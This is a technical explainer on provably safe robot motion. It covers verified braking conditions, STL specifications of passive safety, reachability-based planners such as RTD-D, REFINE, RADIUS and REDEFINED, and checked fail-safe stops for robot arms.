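$$\frac{(v-bt)^2}{2b}+V\frac{v-bt}{b}=\left(\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\frac{v}{b}\right)-\left(vt-\frac{b}{2}t^2+Vt\right).$$

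While the robot brakes, the required distance shrinks by the maximum amount that the real distance can, so the invariant still holds. If the robot accelerates, the extra distance for the delay ensures that the invariant holds at the end of the cycle. A robot that finds no safe new curve can therefore always brake on its current one.

Because the prover, KeYmaera, treats $A$, $b$, $V$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols, one proof covers every robot and crowd the model applies to, as long as $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive and $A$ and $V$ are not negative. The proof also covers curved paths. It shows that the robot stays within a square around its last position, where the size of the square depends on how far the robot has driven, so it doesn't need to solve the equations for the curve.

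The model also does not specify how the robot chooses among the curves that pass the check, so the proof holds whether a planner picks the fastest, the smoothest or one at random. This is an advantage over a simulation, which can test only one program with one set of numbers at a time.

*On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) contains the first version of these proofs. For the 2017 journal version, Mitsch and colleagues repeated the safety proofs in a newer prover, KeYmaera X. They wrote 12 lines of hints for the passive safety proof, and the prover filled in the rest with 51,956 steps in 268 seconds. The static safety proof took 30,355 steps and 89 seconds.

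*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) still uses this method, applying KeYmaera X to a controller from Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles. The paper's model replaces the detailed control law with a free choice of curvature and acceleration, which makes it simple enough to verify.

A proof of this kind is about the model, so it cannot show that a real robot's brakes achieve $b$ or that nobody nearby moves faster than $V$. Mitsch and colleagues therefore derive checks for the robot to run while it drives. They prove separately that a robot can make progress under these rules.

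### Imperfect sensors and brakes

The basic formula assumes that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and that its brakes always deliver $b$. Mitsch and colleagues prove three more versions, each of which drops one of these assumptions. The table applies them to the robot at walking pace.

| Imperfection | Change to the formula | Example | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 1.70 m |
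| Error in position of up to $\Delta_p$ | Add $\Delta_p$ | 0.1 m | 1.80 m |
| Error in speed of up to $\Delta_v$ | Replace $v$ with the measured speed plus $\Delta_v$ | 0.1 m/s | 1.92 m |
| Brakes that may deliver only a fraction $\Delta_a$ of $b$ | Replace $b$ with $\Delta_a b$ | 0.8 | 2.10 m |

The version for weak brakes covers a robot that accelerates on a good surface and then has to brake on a slippery one. Weak brakes increase the required distance because they lengthen both the robot's braking distance and the time the obstacle has to approach. With all three changes in one formula, the robot needs 2.47 metres. This is slightly more than adding the three separate increases would give, because the weaker brakes also have to stop the robot from the higher speed.

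These versions assume a firm limit on each error. If the limit comes from a statistical confidence interval, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

Other versions reduce the required distance by using the robot's planned acceleration $a$ in place of $A$ when $a$ is less than $A$. The example robot needs 1.70 metres to accelerate fully but 1.60 metres to hold its speed. With full braking, $a=-b$, the delay term disappears, leaving the 1.50 metres of the invariant. The formula needs a separate case for a robot that will stop before the cycle ends, because it would otherwise treat the robot as rolling backwards for the rest of the cycle.

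A tight curve can reduce the required distance even further. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that drives at 4 metres per second round a circle 2 metres in circumference. In one second it goes round twice and never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started, but the basic formula counts all 4 metres travelled. They prove that the robot may also accept a curve if no obstacle can reach the circle before the robot has stopped.

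### Steering by the permitted speed

Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, built a complete controller around the verified condition. They solve it for the speed, with $d$ as the ordinary distance to the nearest obstacle:

$$v_{max}=b\sqrt{\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\varepsilon^2+\frac{V^2}{b^2}+\frac{\sqrt2\,d}{b}}-V-(A+b)\varepsilon.$$

The $\sqrt2$ accounts for the difference between the ordinary distance and the one used in the proof. The robot may accelerate for another cycle if its speed is below $v_{max}$, and otherwise it must brake.

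The controller steers with a potential field, in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Potential fields usually offer no guarantee among moving obstacles. In SafeGuardPF, the repulsion points in the direction in which $v_{max}$ rises fastest, which is directly away from the nearest obstacle. The guarantee comes from the speed limit, which holds whichever way the robot turns, so it does not depend on the steering.

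The calculation needs only the nearest obstacle, so it takes the same time in a crowd as in an empty room, whereas PassAvoid slows down as obstacles are added. But the formula ignores direction, so a person behind the robot restricts its speed as much as one in front, even if the robot is driving away.

Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues ran two simulated robots in an arena of about 4.5 by 4.5 metres, and then a real Pioneer P3-AT robot with a person walking across its path. The real robot slowed as the person approached, turned away, and continued once the person had passed. It slowed again when the person stood near its destination. Walls also slowed the robots, because the controller assumes that a wall might move. With the paper's example values (acceleration and braking at 0.3 metres per second squared, obstacles moving at up to 0.75 metres per second, and a cycle of 0.1 seconds), a wall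 2.25 metres away limits a robot to 0.42 metres per second. The experiments show that the condition is practical on a real robot, but they are too few to measure how often collisions happen.

### Passive safety in signal temporal logic

The proof concludes that whenever the robot's speed is not zero, its distance from every obstacle is positive. Engineers can check recordings of real or simulated robots against this property if they write it in a formal language. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that such languages reduce ambiguity and let a computer evaluate a trajectory efficiently.

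Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a widely used language of this kind. It describes signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. A formula starts from comparisons such as $d>0$ and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It can also contain operators for time. The operator $G_{[0,T]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to $T$", and $F_{[0,T]}$ means "at some moment from 0 to $T$". Passive safety translates directly:

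$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(v>0\ \rightarrow\ d>0\big).$$

STL also gives each recording a robustness score. A positive score means that the recording satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it violates it, and the size of the score shows by how much. For a comparison such as $d>0$, the score is the margin, here $d$. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "at every moment" takes the smallest score over the interval. "If $v>0$ then $d>0$" is the same as "$v$ is not above 0, or $d$ is", so the score for passive safety is

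$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\ \max\big(-v(t),\ d(t)\big).$$

This score ignores speed when the robot only drives forwards. Such a robot's speed $v$ is never negative, and neither is the distance $d$, so the larger of $-v$ and $d$ is always $d$, and the score is the smallest distance in the recording. Any contact gives a score of zero, whether the robot was parked or driving at full speed, so a score of zero does not show whether the formula holds.

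Definitions of STL also differ on whether a comparison is true when its margin is exactly zero. In *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025) it is, so a robot touching somebody would still pass the distance test. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses a strict inequality, so the same robot would fail.

Two small thresholds solve both problems. Let $v_s$ be the speed below which the robot counts as stopped, and $d_s$ the distance below which it counts as touching something. Then

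$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(v>v_s\ \rightarrow\ d>d_s\big),\qquad \rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\ \max\big(v_s-v(t),\ d(t)-d_s\big).$$

Suppose $v_s$ is 0.01 metres per second and $d_s$ is 0.05 metres. A robot brakes as a person approaches, and the person then bumps into it:

| Time | Speed | Distance | Score at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.60 m/s | 1.20 m | 1.15 |
| 0.5 s | 0.30 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.45 |
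| 1.0 s | 0 | 0.10 m | 0.05 |
| 1.5 s | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The smallest score is 0.01, so the recording satisfies the formula despite the contact. The numbers mix metres with metres per second, so the sign of the score is more informative than its size unless the engineer scales the two quantities first.

### When a robot counts as stopped

The choice of the threshold $v_s$ can decide whether a run passes. If the robot in the table had still been rolling at 0.02 metres per second when the person touched it, the last score would have been −0.01 and the run would have failed. With a threshold of 0.05 metres per second, the same contact would score 0.03 and the run would pass.

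A threshold of zero is a poor default because speed sensors are noisy. If the sensor of a parked robot reads 0.003 metres per second, the formula treats the robot as moving. Any contact then counts as a violation, and the test becomes a test of absolute safety. Mitsch and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a robot with an inexact speed sensor can still detect when it has stopped.

A higher speed threshold for counting as stopped shortens the distance the robot needs. If the threshold is 0.1 metres per second, the robot at walking pace can stop braking slightly earlier, and its required distance falls from 1.70 to 1.60 metres. However, it may still be moving at 0.1 metres per second when it touches somebody. Any claim that a robot is passively safe should therefore state the threshold.

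### From a recording to a guarantee

The STL formula concerns only what happened, so an engineer can check it on a single recording using the speed and distance at each moment. Testing whether a state was p-safe requires much more information, because the definition covers braking trajectories that the robot never carried out and places that obstacles might have reached.

However, the recording must be long enough. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) notes that every STL formula needs a signal of a certain minimum length, which is $T$ for passive safety. Success is certain only at the end of this period, although a violation is final as soon as it occurs. If the recording consists of samples, it can also miss a brief contact that occurs between samples.

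A recording that satisfies the formula does not show that the robot is passively safe in general. A robot that races past a queue of people satisfies the formula if nobody steps out. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) contrasts STL with differential dynamic logic, which includes a model of the system in the formula itself, so a proof covers every run of the model. STL keeps the requirement separate from the system, and its inventors meant it for monitoring signals. Ahmad and Jeannin have proposed signal temporal dynamic logic, which combines the two.

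For the same reason, a controller cannot keep the formula true by checking only the formula. Suppose the example robot is driving at 1 metre per second and a person stands 0.3 metres ahead. The distance is positive, so the formula holds, but the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop and will hit the person even if it brakes at once. The controller needs a condition that fails early enough for it to act, such as the braking invariant. This invariant implies the formula, and the robot can always keep the invariant true by braking.

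An engineer can put the invariant into STL as well:

$$G_{[0,T]}\left(v>0\ \rightarrow\ D>\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\frac{v}{b}\right).$$

This version gives the robot that raced past the queue a negative score even though it touched nobody, so it can reveal a dangerous controller before the first collision. But the engineer must supply values for $b$ and $V$, and the reliability of the result depends on how accurate those values are.

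Control barrier functions work similarly. A barrier function is positive in safe states, and the controller uses only commands that keep it from becoming negative. Here the function would be the spare distance, $D-v^2/(2b)-Vv/b$. *CBF-Based Motion Planning for Socially Responsible Robot Navigation Guaranteeing STL Specification* (2024) uses barrier functions to guarantee that a robot among people satisfies STL formulas, and *High Order Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) develops related functions for temporal logic more generally.

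Published STL formulas for collision avoidance tend to leave out the robot's speed. One example in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* requires a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle at all times. A formula in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* requires a robot to stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle along one axis or the other for 100 time steps, and to reach its goal. A stationary robot would violate both formulas if somebody walked up to it.

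*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) shows how such a formula can arise. It starts from the everyday requirement that a car should "never cause a collision in traffic". Because this is ambiguous, it substitutes the requirement that the car never be in a collision within a given period, which is easy to write in STL. The result is absolute safety for a limited time, regardless of who causes a collision. Passive safety keeps part of the original meaning because it replaces the question of who caused a collision with whether the robot was moving, which a speed sensor can measure.

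## Planners that end every trajectory in a stop

PassPMP plans several seconds ahead, but it has to simulate braking trajectories from every branching point while the robot is driving. Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD) does most of the computation before the robot sets off, by working out where the robot could be under each trajectory it might choose. All of these trajectories end in a stop.

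*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) describes a version of RTD for stationary obstacles. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) applies RTD to a detailed simulation of a passenger car, which drove at up to 15 metres per second along a two-lane road and detected each obstacle only when it came within sensor range. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues extend the method to moving obstacles and call the result RTD-D.

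### Moving, braking and stopped

RTD-D describes a whole trajectory with a few numbers, the trajectory parameters $k$. Vaskov and colleagues used it on a Segway and on a small electric vehicle. For both robots, $k$ has two parts, one for how sharply the robot turns and one for how fast it drives, so each trajectory is an arc. The robot follows it in three phases:

1. In the moving phase, it drives along the arc at constant speed for $\tau_{plan}$ seconds, which is the time the planner has to find the next trajectory.
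2. In the braking phase, it stays on the arc while its speed falls steadily to zero.
3. In the stopped phase, it stands still until $t_f$, the end of the planned period.

Both robots had a $\tau_{plan}$ of 0.5 seconds. At its top speed of 5 metres per second, the electric vehicle would cover 2.5 metres in the moving phase and another 4.2 metres in a 1.7-second braking phase.

The robot usually carries out only the first, moving phase of each trajectory. During that phase, the planner looks for a new trajectory that starts where the phase ends. If it finds one in time, the robot switches to it instead of braking. Otherwise, the robot follows the old trajectory to a stop.

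### Working out the reachable set in advance

A real robot never follows an arc exactly, partly because its wheels take time to turn. Vaskov and colleagues therefore use two models. A detailed model predicts what the robot will do, and a simple one produces the arcs. A function $g$ limits how fast the robot can drift away from the arc, so the simple model with an added disturbance covers everything the detailed model can do:

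$$\dot{x}=f(t,x,k)+g(t,k)\circ d(t),\qquad d(t)\in[-1,1]^2.$$

Here $x$ is a position on the floor, $f$ is the motion along the arc, and $d$ is an unknown disturbance that may push the robot in any direction. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying each of the two coordinates separately. The forward reachable set contains every combination of time, position and parameters that this equation allows, starting from any point on the robot's body.

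This set is too complicated to describe exactly, so a computer finds a polynomial $w(t,x,k)$ that is at least 1 wherever the robot might be. The polynomial may also reach 1 at places the robot cannot get to, which makes the planner more cautious than necessary but no less safe. The computer uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The proof covers every time, place and parameter at once. The computer solves one such problem for each phase, starting from all the places where the previous phase could have ended.

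The weak point is $g$, which Vaskov and colleagues obtained by simulating the detailed model from various starting conditions and fitting polynomials that lie above the errors they saw. If the real robot drifts further than the simulated one did in any of those runs, the reachable set no longer contains it.

Once the robot is driving, the planner needs a prediction of the obstacles. RTD-D accepts any prediction that contains every obstacle at every moment up to $t_f$. The growing discs qualify, and so does a narrower forecast if it is correct. The planner then keeps only the parameters

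$$K_{safe}=\{k:\ w(t,x,k)<1\ \text{for every predicted time and place}\ (t,x)\}.$$

Like PassPMP, it then chooses among them by minimising a cost, such as the distance to the next waypoint.

### Where the definition enters

Vaskov and colleagues call a moving robot "not-at-fault" if it is not touching any obstacle, and they count a stationary robot as always not-at-fault. This definition is equivalent to passive safety, although it does not settle whether a stopped robot deserves no blame.

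The planner relies on the second part of the definition to finish its check, because it can then ignore everything after $t_f$.

RTD-D is slightly stricter than its definition of safety requires. Every trajectory has the same $t_f$, so the robot stops before then on a slow one. The planner rejects such a trajectory if an obstacle might hit the stopped robot before $t_f$, even though the definition allows that collision.

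The proof that the robot is not-at-fault at all times uses induction, like the one for PassAvoid, and starts from a safe trajectory such as standing still. But when RTD-D finds no new trajectory, the robot finishes the old one without checking it again, so RTD-D avoids the difficulty PassAvoid has when a new view shows less than the old one.

### How far the robot must see

The check covers only the obstacles that the robot has detected, so anything further away must be too far off to matter. Vaskov and colleagues prove that this holds if the sensors detect every obstacle within a distance

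$$\delta\ \ge\ (t_f+\tau_{plan})(v_{max}+v_{obs})+2\varepsilon,$$

where $v_{max}$ is the robot's top speed, $v_{obs}$ is the top speed of any obstacle, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the robot's estimate of where it will be.

The proof adds up how far the robot and an obstacle can approach each other during two periods. The planner works from what the sensors detect at the start of a cycle, and the new trajectory begins $\tau_{plan}$ seconds later. In that time, the two can approach by at most $\tau_{plan}(v_{max}+v_{obs})$. During the new trajectory, which lasts $t_f$ seconds, they can approach by at most another $t_f(v_{max}+v_{obs})$. Each period also adds one position error to the total.

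As an illustration, take the electric vehicle at up to 5 metres per second, among people who move at up to 1.5 metres per second. Let $\tau_{plan}$ be 0.5 seconds, $\varepsilon$ 0.1 metres and $t_f$ 2.5 seconds, which leaves a small margin after the stop. The vehicle must then detect everything within

$$(2.5+0.5)(5+1.5)+2\times0.1=19.7\ \text{metres}.$$

This is more than the vehicle needs, because the theorem assumes it drives at top speed for all 3 seconds. It would actually cover 2.5 metres while finishing the old moving phase and 6.7 metres on the new trajectory, so a sensing horizon of 13.9 metres would be enough.

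Planning time counts twice toward the required distance, because the robot waits for the new trajectory and then needs a moving phase of the same length. If the planner in this example took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.5, the required distance would fall from 19.7 to about 16.5 metres. A faster computer can therefore make up for a sensor with a shorter range.

The theorem does not cover obstacles hidden behind other objects. For these, Vaskov and colleagues suggest the worst-case treatment that Bouraine and colleagues used.

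### Checking a moving obstacle at a finite number of points

A prediction covers infinitely many points in space and time, so a planner with half a second cannot evaluate $w$ at every one. Vaskov and colleagues prove that a finite sample of points is enough if the planner first slightly enlarges each obstacle.

To sample in space, the planner widens the obstacle by a buffer $b$ and places points around the edge of the widened shape, at most $2b$ apart. A rectangular robot can push a corner between two points without touching either, but a right-angled corner can reach at most $b$ past a gap of width $2b$. The buffer is also $b$ wide, so the corner cannot reach the real obstacle. The gap must also be narrower than the robot, or the whole robot could drive through.

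The points can be further apart for a round robot, because a round edge bulges less far through a gap. The Segway has a radius of 0.38 metres, so with a buffer of 0.1 metres the points could be 0.51 metres apart. (The paper's formula for round robots describes $R$ as the diameter, but the geometry works only if $R$ is the radius.)

Sampling in time needs a second buffer, $b_t$. Suppose the robot is more than $b_t$ from an obstacle at one sampled moment and again at the next. To touch in between, they would have to close a gap of more than $b_t$ and then open one of the same size, which is a relative movement of more than $2b_t$. They cannot do this if the two moments are no further apart than

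$$\tau_{disc}=\frac{2b_t}{v_{max}+v_{obs}}.$$

Both buffers were 0.1 metres in the tests. In the illustration above, the planner would therefore have to check one moment every 0.031 seconds, or 83 in all. Including the position error enlarges a box 1 metre square to 1.6 metres square, and its edge needs 32 points. Checking one moving box whose path is known thus takes 2,656 polynomial evaluations, which a computer can do quickly.

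The buffers make narrow gaps impassable. The electric vehicle is 1.3 metres wide, and with 0.3 metres added to each obstacle it needs a gap of at least 1.9 metres, before any allowance for drift. Smaller buffers would let it through tighter gaps but would require more points and more moments.

### The tests of RTD-D

Vaskov and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each robot, 100 for each number of obstacles from one to ten. The obstacles were boxes that followed random paths at constant speed. The Segway drove in a 20 by 10 metre area and the electric vehicle in a 60 by 10 metre area.

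A state-lattice planner, which searches a network of ready-made short motions, attempted the same tasks for comparison. Its plans also included braking, but it checked them without a guarantee that the robot would follow them closely enough.

| Robot and planner | At-fault collisions | Goal reached | Average speed | Average peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, RTD-D | 0% | 100% | 1.17 m/s | 1.90 m/s |
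| Segway, state lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.37 m/s | 1.99 m/s |
| Electric vehicle, RTD-D | 0% | 90.7% | 2.18 m/s | 4.91 m/s |
| Electric vehicle, state lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% | 2.87 m/s | 4.64 m/s |

In trials where both planners reached the goal, RTD-D was on average 15 per cent slower on the Segway and 24 per cent slower on the electric vehicle. Across all trials, it reached the goal more often. A robot could be not-at-fault by never moving, so the goal rates are as important as the collision rates. The electric vehicle could not reverse or turn on the spot, and obstacles sometimes trapped it.

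The state-lattice planner's collision rates depend partly on how much Vaskov and colleagues widened its obstacles. They increased the widening in steps until the planner collided in fewer than 10 per cent of the Segway trials and fewer than 20 per cent of the electric-vehicle trials. More widening might have reduced collisions further, but the robot would probably have got stuck in more trials. The table shows that a braking plan alone does not prevent at-fault collisions, but it does not show the lowest collision rate such a planner could achieve.

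The results also include only at-fault collisions. The boxes did not react to the robots, so some may have hit a stopped robot, but the paper gives no figure for such collisions.

Both real robots then drove among virtual obstacles. The Segway drove indoors at up to 1.5 metres per second with up to three obstacles, and the electric vehicle drove outdoors at up to 3 metres per second, with a safety driver, past virtual people and cyclists. These tests show that the robots could follow their planned trajectories and that the planner was fast enough, but they do not test whether the robots can detect real people and predict their motion well enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

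### REFINE: a full model of the car

RTD-D relies on a simple model and a limit on that model's error. The limit is hard to establish for a car at speed, where the tyres matter, and a generous limit makes the reachable set very large. *REFINE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) keeps the same definition of not-at-fault but replaces the simple model. It computes the reachable set from a model that includes front and rear tyre forces and has six state variables, among them sideways speed and rate of turn.

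They made this manageable in two ways. First, they designed a controller that cancels much of the complicated behaviour of the car, so that what remains is close to a linear system. Second, they replaced the polynomials with zonotopes, which are shapes made by sliding a point along a fixed set of line segments, called generators:

$$Z=\Big\{c+\sum_{i}\beta_i g_i\ :\ -1\le\beta_i\le1\Big\}.$$

The point $c$ is the centre and the $g_i$ are the generators. In two dimensions, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. Each zonotope covers everywhere the car might be during one short interval, so the planner doesn't need to sample moments in time. Changing the trajectory parameters within a certain range moves the zonotope without changing its shape, which makes collisions easy to calculate.

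The definition requires the car to stop completely, but the controller's proof covers only the approach to zero speed. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the car stops within 0.1 seconds of slowing to 0.15 metres per second. They chose 0.1 seconds because the car never took longer when they observed it.

REFINE was tested in 1,000 simulated drives along a kilometre of three-lane motorway, with up to 24 moving vehicles and up to 5 parked ones. Each drive ended when the car completed the kilometre, crashed or stopped.

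| Planner | Reached the end | Stopped | Crashed | Average speed | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE, intervals of 0.01 s | 83% | 17% | 0% | 24.8 m/s | 0.52 s |
| RTD with polynomials | 64% | 36% | 0% | 24.8 m/s | 0.05 s |
| Fixed library of trajectories, dense | 70% | 30% | 0% | 23.6 m/s | 12.42 s |
| Model-predictive control, no planned stop | 68% | 3% | 29% | 27.4 m/s | 40.89 s |

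REFINE's tighter reachable sets let it find a path where RTD with polynomials had to stop. The fixed library offered only a discrete set of trajectories rather than a continuous range. The last planner crashed in 29 per cent of drives because it checked for collisions only at separate moments and had no braking manoeuvre to fall back on. Every planner was supposed to produce a plan within 3 seconds, but the simulation must have waited for the slower ones, so their success rates would be lower on a real road.

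In 17 per cent of drives, REFINE left the car standing on a motorway. The other vehicles never changed speed or lane, so the next one in the car's lane would have hit it. The simulation ended before that and counted the drive as a safe stop, which is correct under the definition of passive motion safety because the car was stationary.

The sensing horizon also becomes very long at these speeds. REFINE uses the theorem from RTD-D and adds half the car's diagonal. For example, a car at 30 metres per second needs 3 seconds to plan, 3 to manoeuvre and 6 to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If other vehicles drive at up to 25 metres per second, the car must detect everything within about 660 metres to satisfy the theorem. If all traffic goes the same way, the car closes fastest on a parked vehicle, and about 360 metres is enough. Vaskov and colleagues had noted that their theorem does not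 account for such restrictions.

Liu and colleagues also ran REFINE on a real one-tenth-scale car that drove at up to about 2 metres per second. In six short trials, they put up to 11 cardboard cubes in its way. In a longer trial of three laps, they threw cubes at least 5 metres ahead of it as it drove. The cubes had stopped moving by the time the car reached them, and the car either finished the task or stopped before it hit anything. REFINE, like RTD-D, limits its model's error using the largest errors in recorded data, which may have missed a worse case.

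### RADIUS: a limit on the probability of collision

A planner that avoids everywhere an obstacle might be gives the same weight to likely and very unlikely places. Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, changed the definition to allow for the difference. Their car is not-at-fault "with a risk of collision of at most $\epsilon$" if it has stopped, or if it is moving and the probability of a collision does not exceed $\epsilon$. They express the condition as

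$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\int_{R_j(p)}q_{i,j}(w)\,dw\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

The function $q_{i,j}$ is the probability density for the position of the centre of obstacle $i$ during time interval $j$. The region $R_j(p)$ is the area the car might cover in that interval under trajectory $p$, widened by the size of an obstacle. The sum counts an obstacle once for each interval in which it might touch the car, so it usually overstates the risk.

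RADIUS cannot compute these integrals exactly in the time available, so it covers each region with small right-angled triangles and replaces the density on each triangle with a quadratic function that is never lower than the density. The integral of that function has a simple formula. In 3,000 test cases with normally distributed positions, the result differed from the true probability by 0.007 on average. The two other methods tested were off by about 0.18.

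Liu and colleagues compared RADIUS with REFINE in 10,000 simulated motorway drives with uncertain vehicle positions and an $\epsilon$ of 5 per cent. REFINE had to avoid a box that reached five standard deviations from each vehicle's expected position. RADIUS reached the end in 80.3 per cent of drives, stopped in 18.9 per cent and crashed in 0.8 per cent. REFINE reached the end in 61.0 per cent, stopped in 39.0 per cent and never crashed. RADIUS therefore completed about 1,900 more drives than REFINE but crashed in about 80.

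In a second test, the car had to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic, with 1,000 trials for each value of $\epsilon$.

| Permitted risk $\epsilon$ | Crashes | Average time to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

Most of the time saved comes between 10 and 20 per cent. Above 20 per cent, the car crashes more than three times as often and saves only another 0.2 seconds.

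The limit applies to each plan separately, so the risk of a whole journey can be higher. A kilometre at 25 metres per second takes about 13 plans. If each plan had the full 5 per cent risk and the risks were independent, the car would crash in 49 per cent of drives. The actual rate was only 0.8 per cent because RADIUS overstates the risk and most plans do not come near the limit. An operator who wants to limit the risk of a whole trip, or of a year of driving, would have to choose a much smaller $\epsilon$.

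### Measuring the distance to a collision

REFINE takes longer to plan in heavy traffic because each vehicle adds more conditions to check. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the definition and the zonotopes but changes the collision check. Its planner, REDEFINED, calculates the signed distance between the car's reachable set and each obstacle. This distance is positive if the two are apart and negative if they overlap, and its magnitude is the width of the gap or the depth of the overlap.

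To find the distance between two zonotopes, the planner adds the generators of the car's zonotope to those of the obstacle, which enlarges the obstacle, and then measures from the centre of the car's zonotope to the nearest edge of the enlarged shape. Michaux and colleagues write these steps as a neural network. The geometry fixes all the network's weights, so it needs no training and gives the exact distance, with no error that could undermine the guarantee.

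Each check took about twice as long as in REFINE, but the distance tells the planner which way to change the trajectory, so it needed about 15 checks per plan instead of 105. The advantage grows with traffic:

| Obstacles nearby | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE, median planning time | 0.49 s | 0.73 s | 1.02 s | 1.59 s | 4.65 s |
| REDEFINED, median planning time | 0.24 s | 0.32 s | 0.38 s | 0.43 s | 0.46 s |

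On the motorway test, REDEFINED and REFINE both reached the end in 82 per cent of drives, with no crashes. With 30 moving vehicles and only 0.35 seconds to plan, REDEFINED succeeded in 84.8 per cent of drives and REFINE in 81.1 per cent. REDEFINED's main advantage is therefore faster planning, which also reduces how far ahead the car has to see.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent planners often use the cycle from RTD-D, in which the robot acts on a new plan only if it comes with a safe fallback. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes such a planner for cars whose view is partly blocked. The car follows an optimistic plan only if, at the next step, it will still have a fallback that is safe wherever the other road users could be. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the previous step. To avoid ruling out useful plans, the planner assumes that other road users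 obey traffic rules, so its guarantee does not hold if someone runs a red light.

Other planners change how the fallback must end. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) requires that the robot be able to reach a chosen recovery place from every state along its trajectory. It contrasts this with FASTER, an earlier planner whose backup trajectory ends at rest in space known to be free. Michaux and colleagues note that stopping can be unsafe in some situations, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking humanoid falls over if a safety system cuts its power.

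SCRAMPPI uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes for every state whether the robot can still reach a target or avoid a collision. The planner can look up the answer instead of searching for a backup manoeuvre each time. A failed search doesn't show that no manoeuvre exists, because the search may have missed one. The learned function in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* gives such answers from the robot's current observations. It can accept a state that passive safety would rule out, where the robot could swerve past an obstacle but not stop in front of it.

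Simulations in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) suggest how much reachability contributes in practice. A vehicle had to complete three laps of a track while random disturbances pushed it off course. A planner that ignored the disturbances crashed in 141 of 540 runs, and one that allowed for their maximum size crashed in 26. In 25 of those 26 runs, the vehicle had started so close to the edge that the planner never found a safe control. RTD-D's guarantee is similarly limited to robots that begin with a safe trajectory.

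*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) tests an indoor robot patrolling among one or two simulated people. Both versions of the planner that used reachability avoided all collisions over three patrols. A planner without reachability was faster but collided because it could not stop in time. The simulated people walked around the robot only when it was stationary, so stopping in time was enough to prevent a collision. Real people who are not looking may still walk into a stopped robot.

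Planners for crowds have mostly moved towards probabilistic methods, as RADIUS did. *CoCoNav* (2026) first proposes motions under soft limits, which it may exceed if it would otherwise have no plan. A separate step then checks both the intended motion and a contingency motion, using margins based on recent errors in predicting pedestrians' motion. The resulting safety is statistical. Tests included simulations and a four-legged robot.

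*Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026) also widens the robot's margins according to recent prediction errors. In 300 pairs of simulated runs with a moving obstacle, this reduced the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0 to 1.33 per cent and added 0.68 seconds to the average journey. Unlike the tests of RTD-D, this one counted all physical contact, whether or not the robot was at fault. That makes the result easier to compare with everyday experience, but there is no proof that the robot will be at rest in the remaining 1.33 per cent of runs.

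## Robot arms and learned policies with a braking plan in reserve

A robot arm that works beside a person can keep a braking plan in reserve, as RTD-D's vehicles do. Its base usually stays in one place, but any of its several moving links may hit a hand, an elbow or a head. The safety check therefore has to compare two jointed bodies in three dimensions instead of outlines on a floor.

Beckert, Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, developed such a check for an arm with six joints. A separate planner supplies a long path, for example to pick up parts and put them down elsewhere, and the checking program certifies the path in short pieces. Each piece ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is a stop that the program checks in advance. While the arm carries out one piece, the program prepares the next:

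1. It plans the next short motion and the fail-safe manoeuvre that would follow it.
2. It computes all the space that the arm would sweep through during both.
3. It computes all the space that any part of a person's body could reach before the arm has stopped.
4. If the two spaces do not meet, the arm carries out the new motion. Otherwise it brakes, using the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous piece.

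An arm that starts at rest always has a checked stop available, so the proof by induction for mobile robots applies to it too.

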